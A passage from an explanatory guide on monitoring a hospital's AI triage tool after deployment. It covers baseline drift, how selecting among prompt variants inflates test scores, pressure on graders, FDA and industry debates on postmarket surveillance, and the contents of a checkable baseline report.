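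An unexplained fall in performance is not a good reason to renew the baseline. If the hospital replaced its baseline of 87.8% with 82%, the alarm would stop, but the tool would still miss about 116 more urgent patients a month than it did before the fall.

Repeated renewal can also hide a decline, even when each decision looks reasonable. If the group accepts any update that loses no more than ten of the 500 test cases, and treats each accepted version as the new baseline, the losses can add up without any single update exceeding the limit.

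| Version | Correct cases | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 440 | | |
| First update | 433 | −7 | −7 |
| Second update | 427 | −6 | −13 |
| Third update | 419 | −8 | −21 |
| Fourth update | 413 | −6 | −27 |

Every update passes, but together they lower accuracy by 5.4 points. Statistical tests of each update might not reveal the decline either. If the third update made 20 cases worse and 12 better, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.16. Comparing the fourth update with the original might show 45 cases worse and 18 better, with a *p*-value below 0.001.

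Keeping the original baseline as a second reference solves this problem. Each update then has to meet two limits, such as losing at most ten cases against the current version and at most 15 against the original. The third update would fail the second limit. The group might still accept it, perhaps because the summaries are much better, but someone would have to sign off on a total loss of 21 cases instead of eight.

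The original baseline also needs maintenance. If a new stroke treatment changes the correct answer for 12 test cases, the group can rescore the original tool's stored outputs against the new answers. The original score might fall from 440 to 431, and later versions would then have to match 431. Because rescoring uses stored outputs, it works even if the vendor has retired the old model.

### Scores that rise without any improvement

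A test set can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Suppose the vendor tries 20 equally good versions of the prompt. Each averages 440 correct cases out of 500, but its results on 60 of the cases vary between runs, as in the earlier example. The best of the 20 would score about 447 by luck. Choosing it would seem to recover everything the first update lost, but new patients would not benefit.

The group should therefore log every run of the test set, including runs of rejected versions, and check the chosen version on the reserve cases. It can also replace a tenth of the regular cases each year, running the old and new cases side by side once so that it doesn't mistake easier cases for progress. It should run the reserve cases rarely and keep them unchanged for comparison with the original baseline.

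Pressure on staff can be harder to detect. In the earlier example, the third doctor's verdicts on 12 disputed visits could have put the estimated sensitivity anywhere from about 80% to 92%. A doctor who knew that a bad result would embarrass the department could raise the score considerably while giving only defensible verdicts. If managers criticised doctors for rejecting too many flags, the doctors could start accepting more of them, and the weekly chart would look stable while the tool got worse.

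Some rules reduce these risks. Graders should not report to the manager responsible for the tool, and nobody's bonus should depend on the tool's sensitivity. Every cancelled or repeated measurement should stay in the record with a reason. The group should thank staff who suspend the tool because of a false alarm, since a reprimand would make the next person hesitate.

### How far medical device monitoring has got

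Medical devices have more developed safety rules than most AI products, but monitoring them after sale is still new. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The agency received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive.

Manufacturers opposed universal monitoring duties. The trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide for surveillance after sale, and that duplicative requirements could harm safety and innovation. This argument has some merit, since duplicate paperwork wouldn't necessarily find more faults. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances, and suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might not need any. This argument is much weaker, because the kidney injury models that Davis and colleagues tested never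 changed, yet their risk estimates became less accurate as the patients changed.

There is a good case for basing the amount of monitoring on risk. The triage tool takes 200 hours of grading every three months. A hospital group that monitored 30 AI tools this closely would need 24,000 hours a year, the work of about 14 full-time doctors. Monitoring only the three most dangerous tools this closely would take 2,400 hours a year.

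In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Institute think tank, Coleman (2025) proposes inspecting devices whose outputs raise objective concerns about consistency. But somebody has to measure a device before such concerns can arise. Without routine measurement, inspectors would mostly find faults obvious enough for a user to notice.

In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association supports risk-based monitoring but wants vendors to be responsible for it. It argues that hospitals struggle to find flaws in models whose workings they can't see, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. It asks for standards that include performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to inform users. It also points out that the FDA's incident reports have categories for malfunction, injury and death,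 but none for a mismatch between the training data and the patients.

The association has an interest in making vendors pay. It also wants the FDA to exempt clinical decision support tools if a clinician independently reviews their recommendations. A vendor might seek that exemption for a triage tool, even though nobody routinely reviews the patients it doesn't flag. Vendors also can't do all the work, because they don't see which patients deteriorated in the waiting room. The American College of Radiology (ACR) stressed local acceptance testing and governance in its own comments.

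Sharing the work would also help with the shortage of cases. Twenty small clinics with 20 urgent patients each could collect 400 cases in a month, provided they used the same version of the tool and the same grading rules. The pooled result could still hide a fault at one clinic, so each would need to check its own missed patients.

Patients asked for measures that the other groups mostly left out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience a faulty device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care. A hospital could count some of these with little effort, for instance by recording repeat visits within a week.

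Hospitals also need to know when a device changes. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain modifications in advance, along with the manufacturer's method for testing them, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new application for each one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 43 plans, 74% described how users would learn of changes. Most of those relied on new labelling or instructions, which a busy emergency department could easily miss, and only 30% used direct correspondence.

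Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity. Low use means that hospitals can rarely rely on an approved plan to see what might change and when to remeasure. It doesn't show that the other 751 devices change without testing, since some may not change at all and others may go through a new application.

In the newest effort, the FDA has awarded ECRI a contract to monitor AI devices in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of US hospitals will provide data for more than 12 months after deployment, and that ECRI will publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are not likely soon. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure, not immediate enforcement. Over 1,600 AI devices are authorised, so ECRI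 will probably have to start with a small share of them.

ECRI also now accepts reports of errors by AI tools through its existing network for reporting device problems. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* says that nearly a third of the 124 quality and safety leaders ECRI surveyed had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Incident reports like those sent to the network can reveal unexpected kinds of failure but can't establish an error rate.

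None of these schemes has much research to build on. Lunde found that only 3 of 1,357 cleared devices had undergone studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found limited mature evidence from systems in routine care. So although the hospital group's procedure for responding to alarms is a reasonable design, trials have not shown that it saves lives.

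### What a baseline report should contain

An outsider should be able to check the baseline without trusting the people who produced it. Reporting guidelines can help with the format: TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations and CONSORT-AI covers trials. But *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* points out that following them does not show that a study's methods were good. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds items clinicians should demand from vendors and hospitals, including the consequences of each kind of error and a documented process for disabling the tool.

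| Part of the report | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, the users, and the harm from each kind of error | Whether the metrics cover the worst harms |
| Plan | The signed plan and every dated amendment | Whether the limits came before the results |
| Configuration | Model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, interface and human review | Whether today's system is the same one |
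| Sample | The sampling frame, missing cases, selection rule and weights | Whether the weights add up to 40,000 visits |
| Grading | The rubric, the graders' interests, their disagreements and any automated grader's error rates | Whether new graders reach similar answers |
| Results | Counts, rates and intervals, overall and by demographic group, with hallucinations by severity and variation between runs | Whether the counts give the published rates |
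| Verdict | Whether the system met each limit, breached it or left the matter undecided | Whether the verdict follows from the interval |
| Response | The monitoring schedule, the alarm rules, and who can suspend and restart the system | Whether the drills worked |
| History | The original baseline, later ones, the reasons for each, and all test runs | Whether small losses have added up |
| Approval | An independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person accepting the risk | Whether the reviewer helped to choose the system |

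The last row follows M-25-21, which requires both an independent review and a signature in an agency's impact assessment. The reviewer's comments must reach the signer, who then can't later claim to have been unaware of them.

The group can test its report by giving it to an analyst who did not work on the project. The analyst receives the 2,000 individual grades and their weights inside the hospital's systems and tries to reproduce the sensitivity of 87.8%. Two doctors who haven't seen the earlier grades then regrade 100 of the visits, including all ten missed patients.
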